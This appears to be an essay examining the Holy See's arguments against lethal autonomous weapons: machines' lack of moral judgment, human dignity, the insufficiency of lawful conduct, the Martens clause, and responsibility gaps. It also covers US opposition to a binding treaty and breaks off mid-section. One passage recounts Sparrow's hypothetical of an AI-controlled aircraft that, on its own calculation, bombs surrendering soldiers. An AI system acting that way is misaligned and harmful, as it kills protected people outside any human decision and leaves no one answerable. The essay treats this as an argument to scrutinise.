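A soldier who buries an anti-personnel mine decides that somebody may die there, but who dies depends on who steps on it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the Ottawa Treaty on land mines. On 24 October of that year, the Holy See (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that mines are incompatible with the principles of humanity and international law because anyone can set them off by accident, especially innocent civilians. It said that "the same concern applies" to all weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and that decisions over life and death "must not be surrendered to machines".

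A pressure plate has no intelligence, so the Holy See's objection cannot be only to advanced AI. But according to the statement, mines are wrong because anybody can trigger them, and a weapon with very good sensors might attack only enemy soldiers. The comparison with mines would then fail as an argument about indiscriminate harm. The Holy See could still object that people had surrendered the decision, but it would need a separate argument for why that is wrong even when the machine attacks only enemy soldiers.

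A soldier with a Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, aims at an attacking helicopter, waits until the missile's seeker has locked on to it, and fires. The missile then takes over only the steering, because the soldier has already decided to attack this helicopter and its crew. The last-step reading would still forbid the Stinger, along with many other guided weapons, but the Holy See has not asked for a ban that broad in Geneva. The answer changes if a person launches a missile into an area to find its own target.

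A ship's captain who has switched on a gun like the Phalanx has little left to decide about an incoming missile. If a crewed aircraft approaches, somebody still has to judge whether it is attacking, lost or friendly. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer, the *Yūgiri*, shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing the gun's intended target during an exercise. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators blamed the ship's gunnery officer for giving the order to fire too early.

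That conclusion fits the delegation reading, which concerns who is at fault. The case is difficult, though, because a captain might reply that he had warned all aircraft to stay away, that a supervisor was watching, and that by switching on the gun he had decided to shoot down whatever came through. That reply is reasonable if the supervisor has time to recognise an aircraft and stop the gun. If not, the captain has decided on a general policy, but nobody has decided about the people in the aircraft. On the selection reading, the gun must not fire at them whether or not the supervisor has time, because its selection of the aircraft settles that the crew may die.

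In automatic mode, a sentry gun shoots whoever enters the strip of ground it watches, which makes it close to a mine with a camera. The officer who switched it on could claim to have decided that everyone in the strip should die, but so could a soldier who buried a mine there. The gun shoots a deserter coming to surrender just as it shoots an attacker, although nobody has decided what should happen to him. If the gun instead alerts a guard, who studies the image and decides whether to fire, both the delegation and the selection readings permit it.

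The last-step reading is the most permissive one for target lists. It allows a strike in which a program such as Lavender supplies the names, an officer approves them, and a pilot drops the bomb, because no machine performs the last step. But if the officer approves whatever names the program produces, the officer has delegated the choice of who dies to the program while appearing to make it. Leo's remarks about lists suggest that he would not consider the officer's signature enough, though he spoke only of a risk and did not condemn every list made with the help of software.

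### Whether a person may choose to kill

A rule that no machine may choose to kill does not imply that a person may. Leo seems to assume that people will sometimes use lethal force, since he demands that it remain under human control. But he can assume this without approving of it, just as a doctor can hand out clean needles without approving of heroin. Other Catholic teaching answers the question of whether a person may ever rightly take a life.

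Catholic teaching allows people to defend themselves and others, even if the attacker dies. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas explained that self-defence can both save the defender's life and kill the attacker. The defender must intend only to save his life and must use no more force than he needs. Strictly speaking, then, a private person who defends himself chooses to stop the attack, not to kill. Aquinas made an exception for people who act with public authority, such as soldiers, who may intend to kill an enemy for the common good.

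The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, adds that defence can be a grave duty for anyone responsible for the lives of others. Governments may therefore use arms to repel an attack, on four conditions. The aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain; other means of ending it must be impractical or ineffective; there must be serious prospects of success; and the use of arms must not produce worse evils than the one it removes. The Catechism leaves the judgment of whether these conditions are met to those responsible for the common good.

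The Church has also narrowed the circumstances in which a state may take life. In 2018 Francis changed the Catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible. A prisoner in custody can no longer attack anyone, so executing him is not defence. The 2024 statement about machines therefore reserves for human beings a decision that the Church rarely allows them to make.

### The dispute over just war theory

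The four conditions belong to Catholic just war theory, which sets out when a government may go to war and how it must fight. In 2026, Leo called the theory "outdated" in *Magnifica humanitas*, which led to a dispute over whether he had abandoned it. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had recently espoused the theory. Leo had already clashed with the White House over the war in Iran and the use of religion to justify conflict, so many readers took his remark as a rebuke to Washington. Some took it as a change in doctrine. Albert, the security scholar, was among those who objected to the remark.

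There is a good case for taking Leo at his word. In his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, Francis wrote that it is now very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war, because the risks of war will probably always exceed its supposed benefits. In paragraph 192, Leo proposed replacing just war theory with dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness, which he called "far more effective and capable tools" for resolving conflicts, according to the USCCB.

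But Angelus News (2026) reports two details that suggest he did not reject the whole theory. He made an exception for "self-defense in the strictest sense", and he complained that the theory had "all too often been used to justify any kind of war". The complaint is about misuse, and people can misuse a sound theory. The exception matters more, because a government that claims to be defending itself has to show that the attack is grave, that nothing else will stop it and that its response will not do greater harm. The Catechism lists largely the same conditions, both as requirements for legitimate defence and as the traditional elements of just war doctrine.

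The most plausible interpretation is that Leo rejects just war theory as a way of justifying wars but keeps the limits it places on defence. Augustine and Aquinas thought that a ruler could also go to war to punish a wrong or recover what an enemy had seized. Leo's exception excludes wars of punishment, and a preventive war would be hard to fit into it. Neither side of the dispute has a reason to let machines choose to kill, and Leo called for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in any war, whatever its cause.

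The dispute does affect what a person may decide. Under the older theory, soldiers fighting a just war could attack enemy fighters who were not attacking anyone at the time. If Leo allows only self-defence in the strictest sense, an officer who has studied every file on a target list may still do wrong by approving the list, unless the people on it are taking part in an attack that nothing else would stop.

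## Why a machine may not decide: moral judgment and human dignity

In its position paper of November 2026, the Holy See asked only that a decision to take a life stay with a person who can answer for it, as InfoVaticana observes. It took no side in the dispute over just war. But if people may sometimes kill, governments can fairly ask why a machine may not do it for them. One of the Holy See's answers is that deciding to kill takes a kind of judgment that machines lack. Another is that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates the victim's dignity. The Holy See's diplomats often combine the two arguments, though an objection to one may not apply to the other.

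### The argument from judgment

Set out in steps, the argument from judgment runs as follows:

1. Killing a person in war requires moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment requires conscience, prudence and the recognition of other people as persons.
3. Machines only calculate, so they have none of these.
4. Therefore no machine may decide to kill a person.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nobody should hand a task to something that lacks an ability the task requires. Most people would accept this. For example, a hospital that let an untrained visitor perform surgery would do wrong even if the patient happened to recover.

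Tomasi made most of this argument in a May 2014 speech, printed in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*. He said that decisions over life and death call for human qualities such as compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". Even if engineers could program a weapon to obey the law, he said, that would not be enough, because moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms". That November, the Holy See (2014) told the Convention's parties that a purely military view of the subject would be "artificially reductive".

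Ten years later, Tomasi's phrase about algorithms reappeared in papal teaching. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis wrote that the human capacity for moral judgment is more than a complex collection of algorithms. Tomasi seems to have used the phrase before any pope did. Mauri's *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* examines the diplomatic statements together with the doctrinal texts.

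The fullest defence of the premises is in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued with Francis's approval. Only six of its 117 paragraphs are about war. In them the Vatican argues that autonomous weapons could set off an arms race and that they make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that force is a last resort. It takes seriously some AI researchers' fear that such technology might threaten humanity's survival, but considers misuse by malicious people the more pressing danger. It objects to the weapons themselves because they lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making", a phrase from Francis's peace message.

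The Vatican explains this lack in paragraph 39 of the note, well before discussing war. It wrote that only a person, not a machine, is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. In its view, only a person is self-aware enough to listen to conscience and to discern "with prudence" what good is possible in a situation.

Pacho used the same language in February 2026, saying that the human capacity for moral judgment "disappears" when autonomous weapons become the combatants (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development*, 2026). In its position paper that November, the Holy See wrote that machines "can make only calculations, and moral judgement cannot be reduced to a calculation". It added that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and "recognizing others as people" (Catholic World Report, *Holy See to UN weapons conference*,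 2026).

According to RIIAL, the Holy See also holds in the paper that the legal concepts of proportionality and unnecessary suffering call for interpretation, good faith and prudent judgment. It stresses that some decisions are irreversible and that people must not entrust these to artificial systems. This helps explain why it draws its line at killing rather than at decisions such as whether to grant a loan, which may also take judgment but which a bank can correct if it wrongly refuses.

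### Prudence on the battlefield

In Catholic moral theology, prudence is the virtue of seeing what is truly good in a particular situation and choosing the right means to it. This may call for boldness, although in everyday English prudence means caution. Aquinas, who built on Aristotle, divided prudence into three acts. A prudent person takes counsel, which means gathering whatever bears on the case, judges what to do, and puts the judgment into effect.

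Suppose a lieutenant is watching a road at night through a thermal sight. A buried bomb killed two of her soldiers there last week. A man is digging at the roadside, and her rules of engagement let her fire on anyone planting explosives. She remembers that farmers in this valley water their fields after dark, and notices that the man has a child with him and is not trying to hide. She concludes that he is probably clearing a ditch. She tells her platoon to hold fire, because she can close the road and have engineers check it in the morning in case he was planting a bomb, but she could not undo killing a farmer.

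A programmer could give a machine every fact in this story, including the hours of irrigation and the cost of closing the road. It is harder to program the step in which the lieutenant realises that irrigation matters tonight, even though nobody listed it as something to check.

For Aquinas, prudence also depends on wanting the right things. He distinguished it from cunning, which finds effective means to an end but may serve a bad end or use dishonest means. The lieutenant is prudent because she cares whether the farmer lives. An officer who held fire only to save ammunition would also have spared him, but would not have been prudent. If machines cannot care about anything, they cannot be prudent, however good their predictions become.

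### Whether soldiers judge before they fire

The premise that killing requires moral judgment, taken strictly, would condemn much ordinary fighting. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, objects that when an autonomous weapon kills, no one at that moment "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". But the same is true when a howitzer crew fires at map coordinates sent by someone else, and an infantryman caught in an ambush may shoot at muzzle flashes before he has thought.

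Armies train soldiers to fire without hesitating. Tomasi said that studies of soldiers' experiences show people to be innately averse to taking life. The best-known evidence is in S. L. A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire* (1947), which claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had data to support the figure. In the 1950s the US Army began replacing bull's-eyes with man-shaped targets that popped up and fell when hit, which taught recruits to fire quickly at a human outline. If hesitation gives soldiers time to consult their conscience, armies were training them out of it long before engineers could build autonomous weapons.

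The Holy See could answer that the judgment can come before firing. The howitzer crew relies on an observer who has seen the enemy position and an officer who has approved the strike. The ambushed infantryman is shooting at people who are trying to kill him, under rules that others considered in advance.

A soldier can also choose not to shoot. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described not shooting an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. A man in that state, Orwell wrote, is "visibly a fellow creature". The laws of war allowed Orwell to shoot, so he was not applying a rule. He had recognised the other man as a person, an ability the Holy See lists alongside conscience.

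On this answer, the premise requires only that somebody has judged the attack recently enough that the facts are still the same. That is easier to defend but rules out less. If a scout has just reported a column of enemy tanks in an empty desert, and a commander sends an autonomous weapon against it, the commander has judged the attack about as well as the howitzer's observer did. The premise has more force against a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because when it finds a target, nobody has judged that attack.

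### Robots that obey the law, and acting for the right reasons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, disputes that good decisions about killing require a conscience. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Arkin spoke at the same 2014 meeting as Tomasi. Tomasi was referring to Arkin's design when he said that programming an "ethical governor" would not be enough.

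Arkin named the ethical governor after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them from running too fast. Before the robot fires, the ethical governor compares the proposed shot with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It permits the shot only if the robot's orders call for it and no prohibition applies. It then searches for the combination of weapon and firing position that would do the least damage to civilians, and blocks the shot if no combination is acceptable.

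Much of Arkin's evidence is about how badly people behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Frightened people also see what they expect to see. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Arkin argues that a robot can wait until it is certain because it has no life to protect.

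He does not claim that such robots exist, and he has supported a moratorium until researchers can show that the robots would perform as he hopes. Albert conceded in 2026 that the evidence about today's systems is also thin. But Tomasi's case did not depend on robots performing badly, so better evidence about their performance would not settle the dispute.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reply to arguments like Arkin's in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They doubt that anyone could write morality down as a list of rules for a machine to follow. Their second argument grants that a machine might make every choice a good soldier would make. They imagine a sociopath who serves in a just war and kills only people he may lawfully kill, but who cares nothing about the harm he does. Most people would object to sending him, even though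 his conduct is faultless. The three philosophers think this is because he cannot act for the right reasons, and they think a machine cannot either.

This fits well with Catholic teaching, which judges an act partly by its intention, as Aquinas does in his account of self-defence. But many people may dislike the sociopath mainly because they do not trust him to keep behaving well. Suppose they could be sure that he would take a village without harming a civilian, whereas a decent but frightened soldier would kill three. The villagers would have good reason to prefer the sociopath. Acting for the right reasons may matter, but it is hard to believe that it matters more than three lives.

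It is also unclear whose reasons count. A guided missile has no motives, but nobody objects to it on that ground, because the person who fired it had reasons. If machines cannot decide anything, as Francis held, then an autonomous weapon does not kill for the wrong reasons any more than the missile does. The argument works better as a complaint about the people involved. When a weapon finds its own target, it may kill a person whom no human had any reason to kill, whereas even a sociopath knows whom he is shooting and why he is allowed to.

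### Whether machines only calculate

The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) recalls that Aquinas insisted on making distinctions before calling an act permissible or impermissible. The premise that machines only calculate needs such a distinction, because it could describe either what machines can do now or what they are by nature.

The premise that machines cannot make moral judgments may go out of date if it describes only their present abilities. In *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, the Vatican wrote that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves open whether later machines could. The premise is safe enough for the weapons that governments are discussing. Owuamanam, writing in 2026, describes them as selecting targets by processing sensor readings, and comparing a heat signature with a stored profile is clearly calculation. But if a later system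 assessed the man digging by the road as well as the lieutenant did, and gave reasons that her superiors found convincing, anyone who had based the argument on current abilities would have to reconsider.

If the premise is about what machines are, better performance could not refute it. In a footnote to the same document, the Vatican considered artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Even if such a machine appeared truly intelligent, the Vatican wrote, it "would still remain functional in nature". It would give suitable answers, whereas human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, a soul and a history of moral formation. The position paper's sentence about calculation does not include the word "currently", so the Holy See seems to have meant it as a claim about what machines are. Tomasi must have meant something similar in 2014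 when he said that a weapon able to comply with the law would still not be enough.

Whether the stronger claim is true depends on an old dispute in the philosophy of mind. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Functionalists, who think that anything organised in the right way has a mind, reply that the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as a brain understands although no single cell in it does. A functionalist can therefore accept the argument from judgment for every weapon in use today but reject it for some possible future machine.

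Santa Clara University's *Antiqua et nova anthropology and social ethics for our technological future* criticizes the Vatican on different grounds, arguing that it separates the human from the technical too sharply, because people can only approach the true and the good by means of tools. The lieutenant saw the man by the road through a thermal sight, whose software turned faint differences in heat into a picture. This shows that human judgment and machine calculation are often parts of the same decision, though not that a machine can judge. Anyone who writes a rule to protect the human part therefore has to specify how large that part must be.

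Readers without Catholic beliefs can accept most of the argument's second premise. Aristotle described practical wisdom without any Christian doctrine of the soul, and an atheist can regard conscience as the ability to hold oneself to a standard and feel guilt when one falls short. These readers have less reason to accept that no machine could ever acquire these abilities. They still have a strong argument against present weapons and can demand proof about future ones. That would justify a moratorium, which Arkin also supports, but not a permanent ban. To defend the word "ever" in Francis's sentence, the Holy See needs either its claim about the nature of machines or an argument that does not depend on what machines can do.

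### The argument from dignity

The argument from dignity starts with the victim. Catholic Culture reports that one of the position paper's four parts is titled "Human dignity and the ethical claim upon LAWS". In the paper, the Holy See complains that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal", partly by "reducing victims to data". An autonomous weapon cannot understand that its sensor readings come from a person, or what is lost when that person dies. Owuamanam, summarising the encyclical, writes that this treats a human being as "a thing to be processed rather than someone to be reckoned with".

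In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image. The Vatican wrote in *Antiqua et Nova* that this dignity does not depend on abilities or success, and that an unconscious person has it in full. An enemy fighter therefore keeps it even when a soldier may lawfully shoot him. The Vatican also wrote, in a passage about surveillance, that respect for dignity forbids identifying a unique person "with a set of data". In paragraph 197 of the encyclical, which CCJR (2026) reproduces, Leo gave "respect for human dignity and the sanctity of life" as a reason for his constraints on military AI.

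Secular lawyers and philosophers had made the argument before the Holy See brought it to Geneva. In the spring of 2013, about six months before Tomasi's first speech, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in a report that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over human life and death. In *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life* (2017), he argued that such weapons treat people as mere targets, who cannot appeal for mercy as they could to a human soldier.

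Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, bases his argument on the right to life. International human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) he argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified. He compares this with a court of law, where a defendant is entitled to have people hear the case and interpret the law, even if a program could predict the verdict accurately. He thinks a person targeted for killing is owed this kind of human deliberation even in war, where there is no trial.

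The Holy See also applies the word "dignity" to people other than the victim. In 2024 it repeated Francis's statement that "human dignity itself depends on" proper human control over the choices of AI programs. Human Rights Watch describes both popes as arguing that handing lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and insulates leaders from the moral weight of what they do. *Antiqua et Nova* similarly ends by quoting the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who called it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". On this view, people who hand the decision to a machine also degrade themselves. That may be true, but it gives governments a weaker reason for a treaty, since international law rarely protects soldiers and officials from degrading themselves.

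### Birnbacher's objection and the replies

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity any more than other weapons do. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), he complains that people use the word "dignity" too loosely, when its proper use is to protect actual people from treatment such as torture and humiliation. He argues that it makes no difference to someone under attack whether a pilot or a machine released the bomb.

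Heyns's point about mercy counts against shells and bombs as much as against robots, and an incident in Libya shows how strong this objection is. In 2020 a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, reportedly attacked retreating fighters although no person had authorised that particular strike. Owuamanam cites the attack as a threshold already crossed. But an artillery shell would have killed the same men in much the same way and given them no more chance to plead for their lives.

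Defenders of the argument can reply that people may be wronged without feeling any difference. If a judge secretly tosses a coin to decide a case and convicts a man who happens to be guilty, the judge has wronged him, even though he serves the same sentence he would have served after an honest trial. This reply is close to Asaro's view. The Catholic account of dignity also implies that a wrong need not be felt, since an unconscious person still has dignity but cannot experience an insult.

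Yet the comparison with bombs also raises a problem for this reply. A pilot who bombs a barracks knows nothing about the individual soldiers inside. If dignity required somebody to consider each victim separately, it would forbid most bombing. The Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity. But neither the Council nor the Holy See in Geneva has condemned every attack on a barracks, so the Holy See's argument must require something less than individual consideration.

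Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, proposes a more modest requirement in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He builds on Thomas Nagel's idea that hostility, even in war, is a relation between persons and must treat the enemy as a person. When a pilot bombs a barracks, someone has decided that the soldiers inside may die. But when a weapon searches a valley and finds men nobody knew were there, no one has decided whether they should live, and Sparrow thinks the necessary relation between attacker and victim is then missing.

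This difference between the valley and the barracks is real, but it comes from how freely the weapon searches. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon against a particular barracks, the people it kills are in the same position as the pilot's victims. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that look for people over a wide area. It gives the Holy See good grounds for singling out weapons that target human beings, but not for treating all of those weapons alike.

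The complaint about reducing victims to data applies to some human decisions too. An intelligence analyst who chooses a target from phone records has never seen the person either. The Holy See may well mean to criticise such strikes as well, since it blames AI in war generally for reducing victims to data. If so, the complaint is fair, but it does not explain what is especially wrong with a machine making the choice.

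People can accept nearly all of the dignity argument without believing in God. A follower of Immanuel Kant can, because Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and so can a human rights lawyer who agrees with Asaro that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has weighed it. The argument gives little reason to object to someone who judges weapons only by their results. That person would rely on Birnbacher's comparison of whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and nobody yet has the evidence to say.

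## Why lawful conduct by a machine would not be enough

The Holy See would object to an autonomous weapon even if it kept to the laws of war at least as well as a good soldier does. In its position paper of November 2026, Vatican News reports, the Holy See called respect for international humanitarian law indispensable but insufficient, because compliance leaves open the prior question of whether anyone may delegate the use of lethal force at all.

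Rules about whom an army may attack do not settle who, or what, may make the decision. Similarly, a private citizen who put a thief on trial would do wrong even if he followed the criminal code to the letter and passed the sentence a judge would have passed, because he has no authority to hold a trial. The ban on blinding lasers is a partial precedent. States prohibited these weapons even though a soldier could aim one only at enemy combatants and harm no civilian. But they did so because of the injury the lasers cause, whereas the Holy See objects to how an attacker selects the victim.

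The Holy See has sometimes seemed to deny that a machine could obey the law at all. In 2021 it told the expert group that people are irreplaceable in applying the law, according to Ecumenical News' *Vatican speaks out in 'killer robots' debate at UN*. The Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) goes further, calling it impossible for autonomous weapons to be "morally responsible subjects capable of complying with international humanitarian law". If that is literally true, no machine could ever act lawfully, and the question of whether lawful conduct would be enough would not arise.

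The two claims are consistent if compliance means more than staying within the rules. A thermostat can keep an office at the legal temperature, but it isn't obeying the regulations. Similarly, a weapon might never hit an unlawful target and still have no notion of duty. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise states that the rules on attack bind persons, not weapons, because an object cannot assume an obligation. American lawyers conclude that the commander must use the weapon lawfully, and they see no further question to answer.

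### The Martens clause

The Holy See's main legal support for its further question is the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian lawyer and diplomat. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates disagreed over how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The great military powers wanted to treat them as criminals, but Belgium and other small states, which were more likely to be occupied, would not agree. Martens got the conference past the dispute by declaring that wider principles would still protect people in cases the treaty did not cover.

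Governments have repeated the clause in later treaties. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in such cases remain "under the protection and authority of the principles of international law" derived from "established custom, from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has almost the same words, so every party to the Geneva talks has accepted them.

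When Jurkovic asked the expert group about humanity and public conscience in 2019, he was borrowing the clause's words. He added that removing human agency is a problem for "the foundation of law" as well as for ethics, OC Catholic reported. In August 2024 the Holy See pointed to that spring's Vienna conference on autonomous weapons as a sign of a growing "conscience publique" that governments could not ignore. In the position paper, it cited the clause for the idea that an act may offend public conscience even if no treaty expressly prohibits it.

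The dispute over whether the Martens clause can by itself make a weapon unlawful came before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s, when the UN General Assembly asked the court about nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the clause was obsolete because the later Geneva treaties had supplied the complete code that the delegates of 1899 were waiting for. Britain argued that the anti-nuclear states still had to find a rule of customary law against the weapons. In its 1996 opinion, the court held that the clause still applied and had been an effective way of dealing with new military technology, but it did not say that the clause alone could outlaw a weapon. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought in his dissent that it could.

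Most scholars have taken a view closer to Britain's. Antonio Cassese argued in *The Martens Clause* (2000) that Martens meant the clause mainly as a diplomatic way out and that it should guide the interpretation of other rules. Theodor Meron, writing the same year, gave the clause more force but doubted that it could make a weapon unlawful on its own, except in extreme cases.

It is also hard to establish what the public conscience dictates. In a 2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, 61 per cent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. But Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that opposition among Americans fell when he told them that the weapons would work better than the alternatives and protect their own troops. Opposition that depends so much on how the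 question is framed is weak evidence of a settled moral conviction.

The claim that the Martens clause already prohibits autonomous weapons is therefore doubtful. The Holy See does not need that claim, since it is asking for a treaty, and the clause can still give governments a reason to make one. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, used the clause this way in 2021, when she said that a new treaty would "fill the gap" in the law and protect the principles of humanity, according to Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on "Killer Robots"*. But a government that does not share the moral objection can decline to act on it.

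### The American reply

The United States has long maintained that existing law leaves no gap. In a working paper for the expert group, the United States (2019) called existing humanitarian law "a comprehensive framework to govern the use of autonomy in weapon systems". Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) applied that framework even to weapons that select targets the commander did not know of when activating them. The Holy See objects most to attacks with such weapons. In 2024 the United States told the UN again that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework", and that states should spell out how the existing rules apply.

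In a statement archived with Wood's *Remarks at UNGA Thematic Discussion on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the American delegation welcomed moral questions in the Geneva talks but insisted on keeping "ethical considerations" apart from "legal requirements".

Washington took a harder line in 2026. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) cites diplomats who said Washington had formally asked at least six countries for support. The United States submitted a paper for the November conference, arguing that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be excessively harmful by their nature, according to the Bulgarian news report *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, which draws on Newsweek. Washington also argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty, update them as technology changed, and avoid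 a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified.

The paper's main humanitarian argument was that autonomous functions, used properly, can put civilians at less risk than weapons without them. On this view, obstructing such weapons would defeat the Convention's purpose. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. As the conference closed, its delegation said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had that week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian. The United States still would not commit to a binding treaty.

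If the humanitarian argument is right, a prohibition would lead to more deaths, and the Holy See would have to defend it anyway. The evidence is too thin to say that the argument is right. The argument from existing law is weaker, at least as a reply to the Holy See. The United States shows that the law already governs attacks with these weapons. The Holy See accepts this, but it has no bearing on whether states ought to let machines decide to kill. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria made a related point in 2025, when its delegate told the Americans that states may add new concepts to humanitarian law when a technology raises new problems, and had done so before, for instance in the treaty on cluster munitions.

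The American view has nevertheless shaped the text on which any treaty will build. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, citing the Washington Post, reports that in September 2026 the expert group narrowed its scope from international law to humanitarian law. This leaves out human rights law, the basis of Asaro's argument against the weapons. The group kept a statement that human judgment and control are necessary for compliance with humanitarian law, but this makes control a means of obeying the law. If a machine could obey the law equally well unsupervised, the stated reason for controlling it would disappear. The Holy See could therefore get the control it wants in a binding treaty, but for what it sees as the wrong reason.

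### Who can answer for a machine's decision

One reason to think that nobody may delegate the decision concerns what happens afterwards. The argument from responsibility has three premises:

1. Someone must be able to answer for a killing in war.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. When a machine makes the decision, there may be no person who can fairly answer for it.

The Holy See's argument concludes that armies must not let machines make the decision to kill. Governments broadly accept its first two premises. In 2019 the Convention's parties, including the United States and Russia, agreed on a guiding principle that people must remain responsible because responsibility cannot pass to a machine, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*. The disagreement is about the third premise.

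The philosopher Sparrow, who later wrote about respect for the enemy, gave the argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would stand trial for a war crime.

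Sparrow then asks who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. The officer who sent the aircraft gave no order to kill prisoners, and the more independently the aircraft acts, the less the officer's orders explain the result. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible, and therefore wrong to use the weapon. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who can choose to kill but cannot fully answer for it, and whom adults cannot fully control.

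The example requires a machine independent enough to relieve its makers and users of blame, but not so much like a person that it could be blamed itself. A drone that homes in on the heat of an engine does not fit this description, because its user chose a tool and is responsible for using it. Even a fairly crude weapon can raise Sparrow's problem, however, if its user cannot know what it will strike, because that ignorance excuses the user.

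Military lawyers often reply that the commander is responsible. Command responsibility, in the strict sense, makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on a version of this doctrine in 1945. The doctrine fits machines badly because a weapon cannot commit a crime and its commander cannot punish it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic raised these objections in *Mind the Gap* (2015).

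Commanders are also responsible for their own orders, and this is the better reply to Sparrow. An officer who releases a weapon over a town without knowing what it will attack there has acted recklessly, whatever it then hits. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander "remains accountable" and must ensure that the use of force is lawful. She still regards letting an algorithm determine life and death as a moral red line that better technology cannot remove. So one can reject Sparrow's responsibility gap and still object to the weapons.

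The remaining gap is narrower and consists of cases in which the officer tested the weapon, limited its use and took every reasonable care, but it still killed people unlawfully. Such deaths can resemble accidents, and people already die in war without any individual being punished. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, no court convicted any of the crew. But states can compensate people even when no individual is guilty, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

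Still, the aircraft in Sparrow's case may have been choosing among targets as its makers designed it to when it bombed the prisoners, so the bombing differs somewhat from an accident in which a shell lands in the wrong place because of a faulty fuse. An army would have to tell the prisoners' families that everyone had followed the procedure and that nobody had decided the prisoners should die.

### Whether a chain of responsibility closes the gap

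In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo divides responsibility among many people. Human Rights Watch quotes him as writing that it must "be clearly defined at every stage", from those who design and develop the systems to those who rely on them for "concrete decisions". In its position paper, the Holy See added those who train and authorise the technology, and asked for documented roles and system records to support their accountability. On 30 October 2026, Leo said that others must be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm, according to El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026).

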